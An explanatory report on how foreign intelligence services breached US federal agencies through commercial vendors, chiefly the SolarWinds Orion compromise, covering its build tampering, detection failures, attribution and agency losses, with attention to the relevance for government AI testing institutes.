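# Breaches of US federal agencies through SolarWinds, BeyondTrust and other vendors, and what they show about government AI institutes

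## Commercial software in federal agencies and how attackers get in through it

US federal agencies run on commercial software and online services, and foreign intelligence services have repeatedly entered agencies through them. In 2020 intruders hid code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that monitors and administers an organisation's servers and devices. Later intrusions used a stolen Microsoft signing key (2023), a key to BeyondTrust's remote-support service at the Treasury (2024) and a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint (2025). A supply-chain compromise, in the broad sense, is any intrusion that reaches its target through a supplier's software, service or credentials.

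A government AI testing institute is a public body that examines advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their developers release them. The United States has one in its Commerce Department (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026), and the United Kingdom has one in its science department (AISI). The breaches matter to these institutes because the institutes are part of ordinary departments, depend on the same kinds of IT and vendors, and may hold information about unreleased models that a foreign intelligence service would want.

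### How departments share and buy IT

A federal department is made up of bureaus. The Commerce Department, for example, contains both the Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical security guidance. A bureau may run its own systems, but the department is responsible for them. In the 23 large civilian agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, the law forbids any IT contract that the agency's chief information officer (CIO) has not reviewed and approved. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, used that rule in March 2026 to collect information about contracts. Its *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) required the top CIO of each covered civilian agency to report approved contracts every month on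 behalf of all its bureaus. CIOs can delegate approvals, so the person who approves a bureau's tool may rank well below the top CIO.

Under OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025), the head of an agency is responsible for the security of the systems the agency operates and those a contractor operates on its behalf. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs the defence of civilian federal networks, helps agencies install monitoring tools, which are also commercial products, but each agency remains responsible for its own defences.

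An agency usually sees very little of the supply chain beyond the vendor that signs the contract. A programme office hires a prime contractor, which may reuse old code, hire another developer, buy a finished product or use open-source components. *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, uses the computer maker Dell as an example. Dell dealt directly with more than 65 suppliers and 150 factories, and knew of a further 200 suppliers and 300 factories with which it had no contract.

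Agencies buy commercial software because the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 set a preference for commercial products wherever they meet the need. Commercial products for email, identity (checking who a user is), network management and remote support easily do so, because a department needs much the same from them as a large company does, and a vendor with thousands of other customers is already fixing bugs and adding features. Writing a federal email system from scratch would be expensive and not obviously safer.

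Agencies are under growing pressure to buy commercial products. In *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026), OMB complained that more than two-thirds of federal contract spending in fiscal year 2024 still went to non-commercial products and services. Agencies must now get a senior procurement official's approval before they seek a custom product. The two-thirds figure covers everything the government buys, so it is a poor guide to how much agency software is commercial. Custom systems can also contain many off-the-shelf parts.

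### Signatures, tokens and keys

Code signing puts a vendor's cryptographic mark on software to show who issued it and that it has not changed since. It lets a laptop display the publisher's name when its owner installs a new program. *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes the mark as an indicator that the developer has approved the software. But if an intruder inserts malicious code before the vendor signs the program, the signature will still be valid.

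An authentication token is a signed digital pass that identifies a user to a service. It lets someone who has logged in to webmail open the calendar hours later without retyping the password. The service checks the token's signature and requires no other proof of identity.

A secret called a signing key produces each such signature, whether on a token or on software. The key is like a passport office's seal. A thief who has the seal can make passports in any name, and border guards will accept them.

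An API key is a secret string that lets one program use another program's functions. For example, an online shop's server sends one to a payment company each time it charges a customer's card. No person is present to type a password or confirm a code on a phone, so anyone who copies the key can use it unless the service applies some further check.

A hosted service, such as Gmail, is software that the vendor runs on its own or rented servers and the customer uses over the internet. The vendor installs fixes and protects the servers. When an agency runs software on its own servers, it has to do both itself.

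A privileged tool is software that needs wide control over other machines to do its job, such as the program an office help desk uses to take over an employee's screen. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) includes antivirus, IT management and remote access software in this group, and gives two reasons they attract attackers. They tend to be on every system in a network, including the servers that manage all the others, and their installers often request more control than the products need, which customers grant without looking further. Many also exchange traffic with the vendor constantly to fetch updates, so an outside connection is not unusual.

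### Four routes in

In a tampered-update attack, the attackers break into the vendor's network and add their own code to the product before it ships. Customers then install it as routine maintenance. CISA explains that the SolarWinds intruders reached the build server, which turns source code into a finished program, and planted a backdoor there. Firewalls at the edge of the customer's network are little help, because the customer chose to install the software. Every customer who installs the update gets the backdoor, and the attackers then pick the few networks worth further work. If a victim removes them, they may be able to return through the same vendor.

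Attackers can get in by stealing a vendor's key to a hosted service, without changing the software. The service has power over its customers' accounts or machines, and the key lets a program use that power. An attacker who copies the key can give the service instructions that look legitimate. Intruders reached Treasury workstations this way in 2024, and the key gave them broad access because the product was a remote-support tool.

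Attackers with a provider's stolen signing key can forge tokens. They create a token in the name of a particular official and present it to the email service, which lets them in. They don't need the official's password or access to the official's computer. They also skip any second login check, such as a code on a phone, because the token is supposed to prove that the login has already taken place. The customer can do little to prevent this, because the provider holds the key and runs the service that accepts the tokens.

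The oldest and simplest of these routes is to exploit a flaw in a product that the agency runs itself. Attackers don't have to break into the vendor. They can use the flaw against any server they can reach, either before the vendor has issued a fix or before the agency has installed it. The agency has more control here than in the other cases because it can patch the server, restrict who can connect to it or switch it off, but it still depends on the vendor for a fix that works.

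The number of these that count as supply-chain compromises depends on the definition. Under CISA's strict definition, attackers must infiltrate the vendor's network and put malicious code into the software before the vendor sends it to customers, so only the tampered update qualifies. CISA uses a separate term, "trusted relationship" attack, for an intrusion that exploits an existing connection between the target and a less secure third party. The stolen vendor key fits that description well, while the stolen signing key fits it only loosely.

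The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2021), defines a supply chain attack differently, as at least two attacks, one on a supplier and then one on a customer that makes use of the first. It lists API keys and signing processes among the supplier assets that attackers target, so attacks using either kind of stolen key count if the key was taken from the supplier. Exploiting a flaw in a product that a federal agency runs does not count, because nobody attacked the supplier. Only the broad sense of the term, any way in through a supplier's software, service or credentials, covers all four routes.

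Checking signatures and guarding build servers help defend against tampering, but not against a stolen API key. Tampering may well be the most common form of supply-chain attack. ENISA studied 24 supply-chain attacks reported between January 2020 and early July 2021, and in about two-thirds of them the attackers targeted the supplier's code. But the sample is small and now old, and it includes only attacks that were detected.

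### Classified networks and "major incidents"

The government keeps classified information on separate networks, which have their own email and are open only to people with a security clearance. Nearly everything else is on unclassified networks, which connect to the internet and run the commercial products described above. This includes ordinary correspondence, draft policy, personnel files and documents that companies hand over in confidence. A year of a senior official's email can be very useful to a foreign intelligence service even if no single message is classified.

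The law defines a related category, "national security systems". In GAO's summary, these are systems used for intelligence work, national-security codes and ciphers, military command, weapons, or the direct conduct of military and intelligence missions, along with systems that must always stay under classification rules. The category excludes routine administrative systems, even when a military or intelligence body owns them. OMB's annual security guidance does not cover national security systems, so the rules described below are for the unclassified side.

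The main statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), requires agencies to notify Congress of any "major incident" and leaves OMB to define the term. Under OMB's January 2025 guidance, an incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to US national security interests, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety of the American people. A breach of personal information is major if misuse of the data would probably cause such harm. Agencies must also treat a breach as major whenever someone accesses, copies, alters or deletes the personal data of 100,000 or more people without authorisation. The White House's list of memoranda contained no newer annual guidance in summer 2026.

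Once an incident is labeled major, the agency has one hour to tell CISA and OMB, and seven days to tell Congress and its own inspector general. If personal data is involved, the agency must send Congress a further report within 30 days of the breach's discovery. A major incident also counts as a "significant cyber incident" under a presidential directive, which can bring in a joint response group from several agencies.

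The one-hour and seven-day limits start when the agency concludes that the incident is major, which may be some time after it detects the intrusion and long after the attackers arrived. The date of a notice to Congress therefore doesn't show the dwell time, the period between entry and discovery. Because the test is whether harm is likely, an agency may have to declare a major incident over a handful of documents if they are sensitive enough, so the label alone is weak evidence of how much an intruder took.

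### GAO's audit of 2020

GAO published its audit on December 15, 2020, two days after CISA had ordered agencies to act on the compromise of Orion. GAO had begun the work in December 2018 and had given agencies a restricted version in October 2020, so the timing was a coincidence. The audit covered 23 civilian agencies, all those under the Chief Financial Officers Act except the Defense Department, and excluded national security systems. GAO drew on NIST's guidance to pick seven basic practices for managing supply-chain risk, compared them with each agency's policies, procedures and other documents, and interviewed officials.

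None of the 23 had fully adopted all seven practices, and 14 had adopted none of them.

| Practice | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight of supply-chain risk | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| A way to identify and document the agency's supply chains | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Agency-wide assessment of supply-chain risks | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Review of potential suppliers before buying | 6 | 0 | 17 |
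| Security requirements for suppliers | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Procedures to detect counterfeit or compromised products before use | 3 | 0 | 20 |

GAO checked 23 agencies for seven practices for managing supply-chain risk, and found the practice fully in place in 16 of 161 cases. The reason officials gave most often was a lack of federal guidance, and several agencies were waiting for a new interagency council to issue some. GAO did not find this convincing, because NIST had published guidance in 2015 and OMB had required agencies to manage supply-chain risk since 2016. GAO made 145 recommendations, and 17 of the 23 agencies accepted all of theirs.

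The audit measured whether agencies had policies and processes, not whether they could have caught a backdoor in a validly signed update. It therefore does little to explain the SolarWinds breach, though some of the coverage came close to treating it as an explanation. Turton (2020), in *U.S. watchdog blasts agencies for failing to implement key tech security safeguards*, pointed out that Commerce, Treasury and State had been both audited and hacked. But GAO replaced the agencies' names with random numbers in the public version, so outside readers cannot tell whether those three were among the 14. A supplier review would probably have passed SolarWinds, an established American company, though a good record of which products ran where would at least have made the clean-up faster.

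The audit is much stronger evidence about priorities, because agencies had been under instructions for four years and most had not started. Even the breach did not change that quickly. *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (D'Souza, 2021), GAO's update to Congress five months later, says that six of the 23 agencies had reported on steps they had taken or planned, and none had fully carried out the recommendations.

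## SolarWinds, 2019–2020: how a signed software update opened agency networks

Many federal agencies used Orion, software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Intruders were in the company's systems for nearly two years before anyone discovered them. From March 2020, SolarWinds' own update service delivered the intruders' hidden code, which investigators call Sunburst, to as many as 18,000 customers. The intruders pursued only a small fraction of those customers. In those networks, they moved on from Sunburst to stolen credentials and forged logins, which would keep working after an agency removed the bad update.

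### First access and a trial run

As investigators learned more, they moved the date of the first break-in earlier. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. By May, the company had evidence that the intruders had been using stolen credentials in its development systems and Office 365 email since about January 2019 or earlier. It still did not know how they had got in. It thought they had most likely exploited a previously unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed a password, or tricked an employee. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

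The intruders used those months to study the company. SolarWinds believes they gathered source code for Orion and other products, and they got into some employees' email accounts. They may also have taken data from the customer portal, though SolarWinds could not determine what the files contained. The portal held customers' names and email addresses and the hardware addresses of registered Orion servers, which would have helped an intelligence service choose targets.

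In October 2019 the intruders added harmless code to an Orion release to test whether it would reach the finished product, and it did. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security firm FireEye, described this test at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). Nobody at SolarWinds noticed the code, and four months later the intruders began inserting a backdoor.

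### Tampering with the build

Programmers keep source code in a repository that records every change. A build server turns that code into the finished program, which the company then signs and publishes. Many of the usual checks, such as review by a colleague, apply to the code in the repository.

The intruders added their code during the Orion build, without changing SolarWinds' repository. CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the tool they used in *SUNSPOT*. Sunspot ran on the build server and detected when an Orion build started. It then replaced one source file with a copy that contained Sunburst, and restored the original when the build ended. Anyone who inspected the repository before or after the build would have seen only the code SolarWinds' programmers had written.

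A failed build could have exposed the intruders, because developers would have investigated it. The intruders therefore designed Sunspot to replace the file only if it was exactly the version they expected. They also suppressed the warnings that their code might have left in the build logs.

The tampered updates carried a genuine signature because SolarWinds signed them after they came off its own build server, as it did with any release. The intruders therefore didn't need to steal a signing key, and a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one infected file to March 24, 2020.

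A second, independent build from the same source could have exposed the tampering, because the two results would have differed. SolarWinds later began building its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three. The company said its old build process was common throughout the industry. It had an interest in saying so, but Mandia, whose own firm was a victim, likewise told senators that the attackers' technique could work against other vendors.

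SolarWinds released the infected versions between March and June 2020. In June the intruders removed their code from the build environment, and Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) suggests that by then they had reached enough interesting targets. Customers who had already installed an infected update still had the Sunburst backdoor. SolarWinds found no trace of it in more than 70 other products.

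### How Sunburst hid and how the attackers chose victims

An administrator who updated Orion that spring would probably have seen nothing odd. Sunburst stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, by which time few people would still be watching for trouble from the update. The delay also defeats automated tests that run a suspicious file for only a few minutes. Once active, Sunburst looked for security and analysis software. It disabled some of these programs, and if it found others running, it tried again later.

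FireEye found that Sunburst disguised its messages as traffic from the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate SolarWinds feature, and stored the information it gathered in Orion's settings files. Orion servers routinely contact many machines, so a little more traffic in the same format was easy to miss.

Sunburst's first message was a routine request to look up the internet address for a domain name. That name included a coded form of the victim's network name, and the attackers controlled the server that answered, so they could see whose network each request came from. Their answer could shut Sunburst down permanently or direct it to a second server for instructions.

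Most of the infected machines that Microsoft studied made the first contact and did little else. Microsoft estimates that the attackers spent about a month selecting victims and preparing tools, then began working by hand inside the chosen networks around May 2020.

In those networks, Sunburst installed a second set of tools built around Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that security testers use to imitate attackers. The attackers prepared a different version for each machine, with its own file name and its own server to report to, so finding one copy did little to help find the others. They also made the new tools start without any visible link to Orion. Microsoft's explanation is that they considered Sunburst so valuable that they wanted to keep it even if a defender caught the new tools.

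Four figures for the number of victims count different things. Two come from SolarWinds. The third comes from the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), where Anne Neuberger, who led the federal response, spoke on February 17. The fourth is in the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), dated April 15.

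| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds | Customers that downloaded an infected version of Orion |
| More than 16,000 | White House, April | Computer systems that the attackers could have spied on or disrupted |
| 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies | White House, February | Organisations known to be compromised |
| Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds | Customers that the attackers hacked through Sunburst |

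The figure of 18,000 overstates the number of hacked customers, as SolarWinds complained when news reports used it that way. It includes customers who downloaded the update but never installed it, and others who installed it on a server with no internet access. SolarWinds estimated its own lower figure from a sample of the address lookups, and the company had an interest in a small number. But its estimate is not far from the government's count, which may also include victims of other methods. Neuberger warned that investigators might find more victims, partly because many of the companies were technology firms whose products could lead the attackers to others.

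By any of these counts, the attackers followed up on fewer than one in a hundred of the customers that downloaded the update. Most of the others escaped because the attackers, a foreign intelligence service, were not interested in them. The exceptions were customers whose own network settings kept their Orion servers off the internet, so Sunburst could not reach the attackers for instructions.

### From the Orion server to cloud email

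Administrators commonly gave Orion sweeping privileges so that it could monitor everything it had to manage, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the main technical alert for agencies. This made Orion a good starting point for attackers. An attacker who controlled the Orion server could use its accounts wherever the rest of the network trusted them. FireEye saw the attackers switch to legitimate usernames and passwords as soon as they could, and then remove their backdoors.

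The attackers were trying to reach the identity system, the servers that hold an organisation's accounts and control who may use what. Many organisations connect this system to services hosted elsewhere, such as email. The organisation's own server issues authentication tokens, and the hosted service accepts them. CISA lists travel, timecard and file-storage systems among the other services that commonly work this way. The key that signs the tokens is stored on the organisation's own servers.

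In some of the networks, the attackers gained enough control over the identity system to steal that key. They could then forge tokens in any employee's name and open that person's mailbox. In 2023, different intruders stole Microsoft's own signing key, which gave them similar power over many customers at once. The forged tokens worked just as well in 2020, but the attackers had to steal a separate key from each victim.

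Organisations often allow certain programs to read mailboxes, for example to archive messages. The attackers added their own credentials to programs that already had this permission, which gave them a second way into the mail. CISA found that this left little evidence, because the access looked normal and some of the cheaper Microsoft 365 licences did not log it. During its response work, CISA also saw attackers target the email of IT staff and the people handling the incident, so it told organisations to discuss the clean-up over separate channels.

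Removing the bad update was not enough for these victims. Even if an agency deleted Orion, the attackers could still use the stolen signing key to produce valid tokens until the agency replaced it, and the extra credentials would keep working until somebody found them. CISA said that organisations where Sunburst had made only the first contact could rebuild Orion and change the passwords Orion had used. Organisations with signs of further activity had to assume that the attackers were in the wider network, and might have to rebuild all of it.

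The industry's quickest countermeasure was to make Sunburst shut itself down. The backdoor would do so if its address lookup returned certain answers, and by December 15, 2020, FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy had arranged for it to receive one. This disabled the backdoor everywhere at once. But it too failed to remove the intruders from networks they had already entered, as Mandia (2021) told two House committees in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*.

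Neuberger called the identity system the hardest part of a network to clean up. Three months after the discovery, the compromised agencies were still cleaning up. An official on the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021) said on March 12 that they were in the third week of a four-week programme. Each agency also needed an independent review of its work, and the last reviews were due at the end of March.

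### Victims entered without Orion

Some victims did not run Orion at all, and others ran it but showed no sign that the attackers had used it. In January 2021, CISA was investigating several such cases and had found the same misuse of tokens in them. In some cases, the attackers had got in by guessing passwords, trying common passwords on many accounts, or using administrators' credentials that the victim had not protected properly.

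The security firm Volexity encountered the same group at an organisation where the hackers had stolen a secret key belonging to its login system, which let them get past the second login check on its webmail. *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023), Longreads' excerpt of Kim Zetter's investigation for Wired, reports that after Volexity's Steven Adair and his colleagues expelled the group from a network, the hackers soon returned through a backdoor they had planted three years earlier and had not used before.

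Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the attackers might have used up to a dozen ways into victims' networks over the year, according to the Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack*. Mandia told senators that the group had been running campaigns for decades and happened to use SolarWinds in 2020. The common name "the SolarWinds hack" is therefore a little misleading. A perfectly secure Orion would have spared most victims, but probably not all, and the attackers would presumably have looked for another way into the agencies they most wanted.

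### What FireEye noticed

FireEye discovered the campaign because it was a victim. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's security staff investigated and found that the employee had not registered a new phone and that somebody else was using the account.

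More than 100 FireEye employees then investigated. They found that the intruders had targeted particular people and information, and had taken the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences. The company announced the theft on December 8, before it knew how the intruders had got in. It then exhausted almost every lead. The earliest evidence of the break-in was on a SolarWinds server, so FireEye's specialists took the Orion software apart and found Sunburst in it.

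FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on December 12 and published its findings the next day. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products on the day FireEye published. By then, the attackers had been in SolarWinds' systems for about 23 months. Customers who installed the first infected updates had had the backdoor on their systems for more than eight months, and the attackers had probably been working inside some networks for about seven.

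Sunburst got past the defences of FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins. The attackers later set off an alert, unrelated to Orion, when they tried to make their access more convenient. Even then they were hard to spot. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports Mandia's testimony that they would be active for a few hours, disappear for a week and then return for a couple of hours.

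### Why federal defences missed it

The security company FireEye found the campaign before any federal agency did. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), several agencies learned from Microsoft that intruders had breached their unclassified systems. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate hearing, asked whether the country would still be unaware of the campaign if FireEye had not come forward.

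Detection systems missed the attack partly because the attackers gave them very little to match. A system that searches for known malicious files or addresses will not flag new code inside a signed update from an approved vendor. The attackers mostly used rented servers in the victim's own country, and gave them names copied from machines on the victim's network. Forged tokens were even harder to catch, because each one was technically valid. CISA advised defenders to look for behaviour that did not fit the user, such as a personnel officer's account opening a database of cyber threats. An agency can do that only if it keeps detailed records of what its users normally do.

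Neuberger partly blamed the failure to detect the attack on the attackers' use of servers inside the United States, because the intelligence agencies have little view of private American networks. That helps explain why those agencies saw nothing, but it excuses the breached agencies much less, since the government can monitor its own networks. Neuberger conceded that even there "a culture and authorities inhibit visibility". The administration's review found significant gaps in agencies' security technology. In March 2021 the White House said it was not seeking new powers to monitor domestic networks.

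The repairs suggest what the agencies had been missing. On the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), an official said that the nine agencies were rapidly introducing encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The programme also had to ensure that they kept proper logs and had software to detect intruders on individual machines. Better logs would also have helped the investigation. According to HSToday's summary of a later GAO report, investigators could collect only limited evidence because some agencies had preserved much less data than others.

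It is less clear whether these measures would have caught the attackers. FireEye had good monitoring and many experts, but took months to notice them. The measures would have improved the agencies' chances of catching them, mainly in the second stage, when the attackers logged in as other people and read their email.

At least one department came close to discovering the breach. According to Zetter's investigation, as quoted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, Justice Department investigators suspected that hackers had breached one of their servers, possibly through a flaw in SolarWinds' software. They contacted the company and pointed to a specific file, but its engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, and after weeks the exchange trailed off. If the engineers were checking the source code, they may have found nothing because Sunspot restored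 the original file after each build. SolarWinds has also acknowledged two customer support cases from before the discovery that it now thinks may have involved Sunburst. In one, two outside security companies also failed to find the cause.

### The attribution to Russia

The US government blames the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Security firms call the SVR's hackers APT29 or Cozy Bear. The Russian embassy denied any involvement in December 2020 (Fortune, 2020). On January 5, 2021, the Trump administration said only that the campaign was "likely of Russian origin". The Biden administration named the SVR on April 15 and said that the intelligence agencies had high confidence in this attribution. Australia and the European Union issued statements of support.

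The government did not publish the intelligence behind its conclusion, so outsiders have to rely on the investigating companies for evidence they can examine. FireEye compared the intrusion with its records of thousands of earlier ones. According to CyberScoop, the company pointed to the hackers' careful data collection, their searches for specific keywords and the type of breach. Mandia said the hackers behaved as if working from a list of intelligence requirements. This is good evidence of a professional intelligence service, but it does not by itself show which one.

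Other companies were more cautious at first. CrowdStrike did not link the tools to any known group in its report on Sunspot, and SolarWinds said in January 2021 that it had not independently verified who was responsible. FireEye's threat researchers gave the attackers a provisional label in December 2020 and did not merge it with APT29 until May 2022. Microsoft noticed that the attackers had put their second-stage tools onto machines between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC, which is 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. in Moscow. Those hours fit a London workday better than a Moscow one, so they are weak evidence of where the attackers worked.

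Even so, the attribution is probably right. Two administrations blamed Russia, the second more confidently, and a company with its own evidence reached the same conclusion after more than a year of further work.

Officials disagreed more about what the SVR had been trying to do. Neuberger argued that the campaign was more than ordinary espionage, because access on that scale could be used for disruption. In April, a reporter asked why it deserved a response when the United States also spies on other countries' networks. An official cited the more than 16,000 systems that the SVR could have disrupted. Senator Marco Rubio, the Senate committee's vice chairman, shared the concern but said that everything found so far pointed to an intelligence operation. Sunburst could have caused disruption by restarting machines or switching off their services. But the attackers left most of the infected networks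 alone and read email in a few of them, which fits Rubio's description better.

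## SolarWinds: what Treasury, Commerce, Energy and other agencies lost

The intruders read email at several federal departments in 2020, but no department has published a full account of what they took. The public record consists of brief official statements, anonymous officials' comments to reporters, and a few documents released later. When a department said it was "affected", it could have meant that it had one infected Orion server that did nothing further, or that the intruders had access to its email for months. No agency has said publicly that the intruders reached its classified networks.

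### Treasury

The fullest record of a loss is a report by the Treasury's inspector general, an internal watchdog, which took more than five years to become public. Bloomberg sued under the Freedom of Information Act, obtained a redacted copy and described it in 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The SolarWinds Hack Was More Humiliating for the Government Than We Thought*, which summarises Bloomberg's story, the intruders took over the highest-level administrator account for Treasury's SolarWinds software on July 6, 2020. They apparently used it to alter an application called Secure Mail. The inspector general wrote that this "potentially allowed access to all e-mail addresses ending in 'treasury.gov'".

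The access lasted 14 weeks and ended on October 12, when Treasury made a change to its systems, apparently without knowing that it was locking out intruders. FireEye discovered the campaign about two months later.

In December 2020, Treasury and its Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave a narrower account to the staff of the Senate Finance Committee. Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, then released a statement, which The Hill's *Senate Democrat says cyberattack on Treasury ‘appears to be significant’* quotes. One of his aides gave Reuters further details, which appear in Lincoln Daily News' *'Dozens of email accounts' were hacked at U.S. Treasury*.

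| | Wyden and his aide, December 2020 | Inspector general's report |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the breach | July | July 6 |
| Email | Dozens of accounts compromised, according to Microsoft | Potentially every treasury.gov address |
| Method | A stolen key to the system that logs staff in to many services at once | An altered mail application |
| Extent of the loss | Full depth unknown | The administrator whose account the intruders used did not know what they had targeted or whether they had stolen anything |

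The two descriptions of the email breach can both be true. Microsoft counted the email accounts it believed the intruders had got into, while the inspector general described how far their access could have reached. The intruders could have opened anywhere from a few dozen mailboxes to the whole department's.

The accounts differ more on method, but CISA saw the attackers both forge tokens and misuse mail applications in this campaign, so they may well have done both at Treasury. In that case, closing off the application in October would not have removed them, because the stolen key would still have worked.

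The inspector general's finding also weakens one of the assurances from December 2020. Treasury officials had told Wyden's office that the inbox of Steven Mnuchin, then the Treasury secretary, was not affected, and Mnuchin said publicly that the department was "completely on top of this". But the application could have opened any treasury.gov mailbox. Treasury could rule out a particular mailbox only if it had records of every mailbox the application had opened, and it is unclear whether it did. Wyden also said in his statement that the intruders had broken into systems in the Departmental Offices, where the most senior officials work.

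The IRS reported no evidence that the intruders had compromised it or affected taxpayer data. That fits the inspector general's report, since IRS staff use irs.gov addresses.

### Commerce

When the story broke on December 13, 2020, a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed a breach "in one of our bureaus" but did not name it. Reuters identified the bureau as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which works on internet and telecommunications policy. Reuters' sources said the hackers had been monitoring email there, according to Fortune's *Suspected Russian-backed hackers breached U.S. Treasury computers* (2020).

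Ryan Higgins, the department's chief information security officer, told a Senate committee the following May that NTIA was the bureau that had found signs of a "potential systemic compromise" and alerted the department's central IT office (Higgins 2021, *Statement of Ryan A. Higgins*). Commerce judged the incident major and met the deadlines for telling CISA, OMB and Congress. The FBI and a Microsoft response team helped investigate.

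Higgins described the procedure in detail but did not say when the intruders got in, how many mailboxes they reached or what they took. In March 2021 the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) was still writing to NTIA for information about the attack.

Someone at NTIA may have found part of the intrusion in the summer of 2020. On August 13, a user uploaded a suspicious file to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with more than 60 security products. In March 2021, Microsoft and FireEye identified the file as another backdoor from the same campaign. The security journalist Brian Krebs concluded from the user's other uploads that the account probably belonged to NTIA's IT staff (*Did Someone at the Commerce Dept. Find a SolarWinds Backdoor*, Krebs on Security, 2021).

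If Krebs is right, the intruders were inside NTIA by mid-August, and an employee was suspicious enough to check a file but probably did not realise what it was. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told the Senate hearing that the government first learned of the threat in early December. That could still be true if nobody passed on the employee's suspicion. Commerce did not respond when SearchSecurity, a trade publication, asked about Krebs's report.

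No public record appears to show whether the intruders reached NIST, the Commerce bureau that now houses the government's AI testing centre. Higgins said that CISA's guidance had helped Commerce investigate bureaus beyond NTIA and that the department had completed every step CISA required, but he did not report a result for any other bureau. In *SolarWinds and Beyond*, Scholl, the chief of NIST's Computer Security Division, testified about the affair as an authority on security at a House hearing on software supply chains.

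The silence about NIST is mild evidence that Commerce found nothing serious there, because reporters and several congressional committees spent months looking for further victims. But Commerce did not even name NTIA in its first statement, and investigators with poor logs can miss an intrusion.

### Energy

In December 2020 the Energy Department confirmed that it had found malicious software on its networks. Its spokeswoman, Shaylyn Hynes, said the investigation had so far found the malware "isolated to business networks only". She added that it had not affected the department's essential national security functions, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Her statement appears in PubKGroup's *DOE*, a news item for government contractors.

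Press reports named several parts of the Energy Department, which a blogger, r-dube, compiled into a list. The list includes the Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories, a field office at Richland, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and the NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation, which moves nuclear weapons and materials around the country. It does not show what happened at each place.

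ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, has reported more than the department did. *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (Dudley and Burke, 2024) reported that the hackers used a weakness in a Microsoft product to breach the NNSA. A later ProPublica article said they stole intelligence from the agency, but did not describe what they stole.

These reports need not contradict Hynes. She said that the NNSA's essential functions had continued unharmed, which leaves open whether anyone had read its email. An office that moves nuclear weapons also has ordinary business systems, which can hold staff lists, travel bookings and correspondence. She also made her statement early, while investigators were still finding victims.

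The best description of anything the hackers took from Energy comes from an Associated Press article, *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails* (Suderman, 2021), based on interviews with more than a dozen anonymous current and former officials. One former senior official said the hackers had obtained the private schedules of Energy officials, including Dan Brouillette, then energy secretary. This claim rests on a single source, but it is plausible because calendars are usually on the same business networks as email. A foreign intelligence service could use the schedules to learn whom a secretary was meeting, and when.

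### Homeland Security, Justice and the courts

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes CISA, which was leading the other agencies' defence. Suderman reported that the hackers had got into email accounts belonging to Chad Wolf, then the department's acting secretary, and to members of its cybersecurity staff whose work included hunting for foreign hackers. On the record, DHS said only that the breach had targeted "a small number of employees' accounts" and that it no longer saw signs of the intruders. Wolf said that he had had several email accounts as secretary, but declined to comment further.

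Losing even a small number of accounts can be serious. If the hackers read the threat hunters' mail, they could have learned what the government knew about them and where it was looking. In the days after the discovery, Wolf and other senior officials switched to newly wiped phones and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

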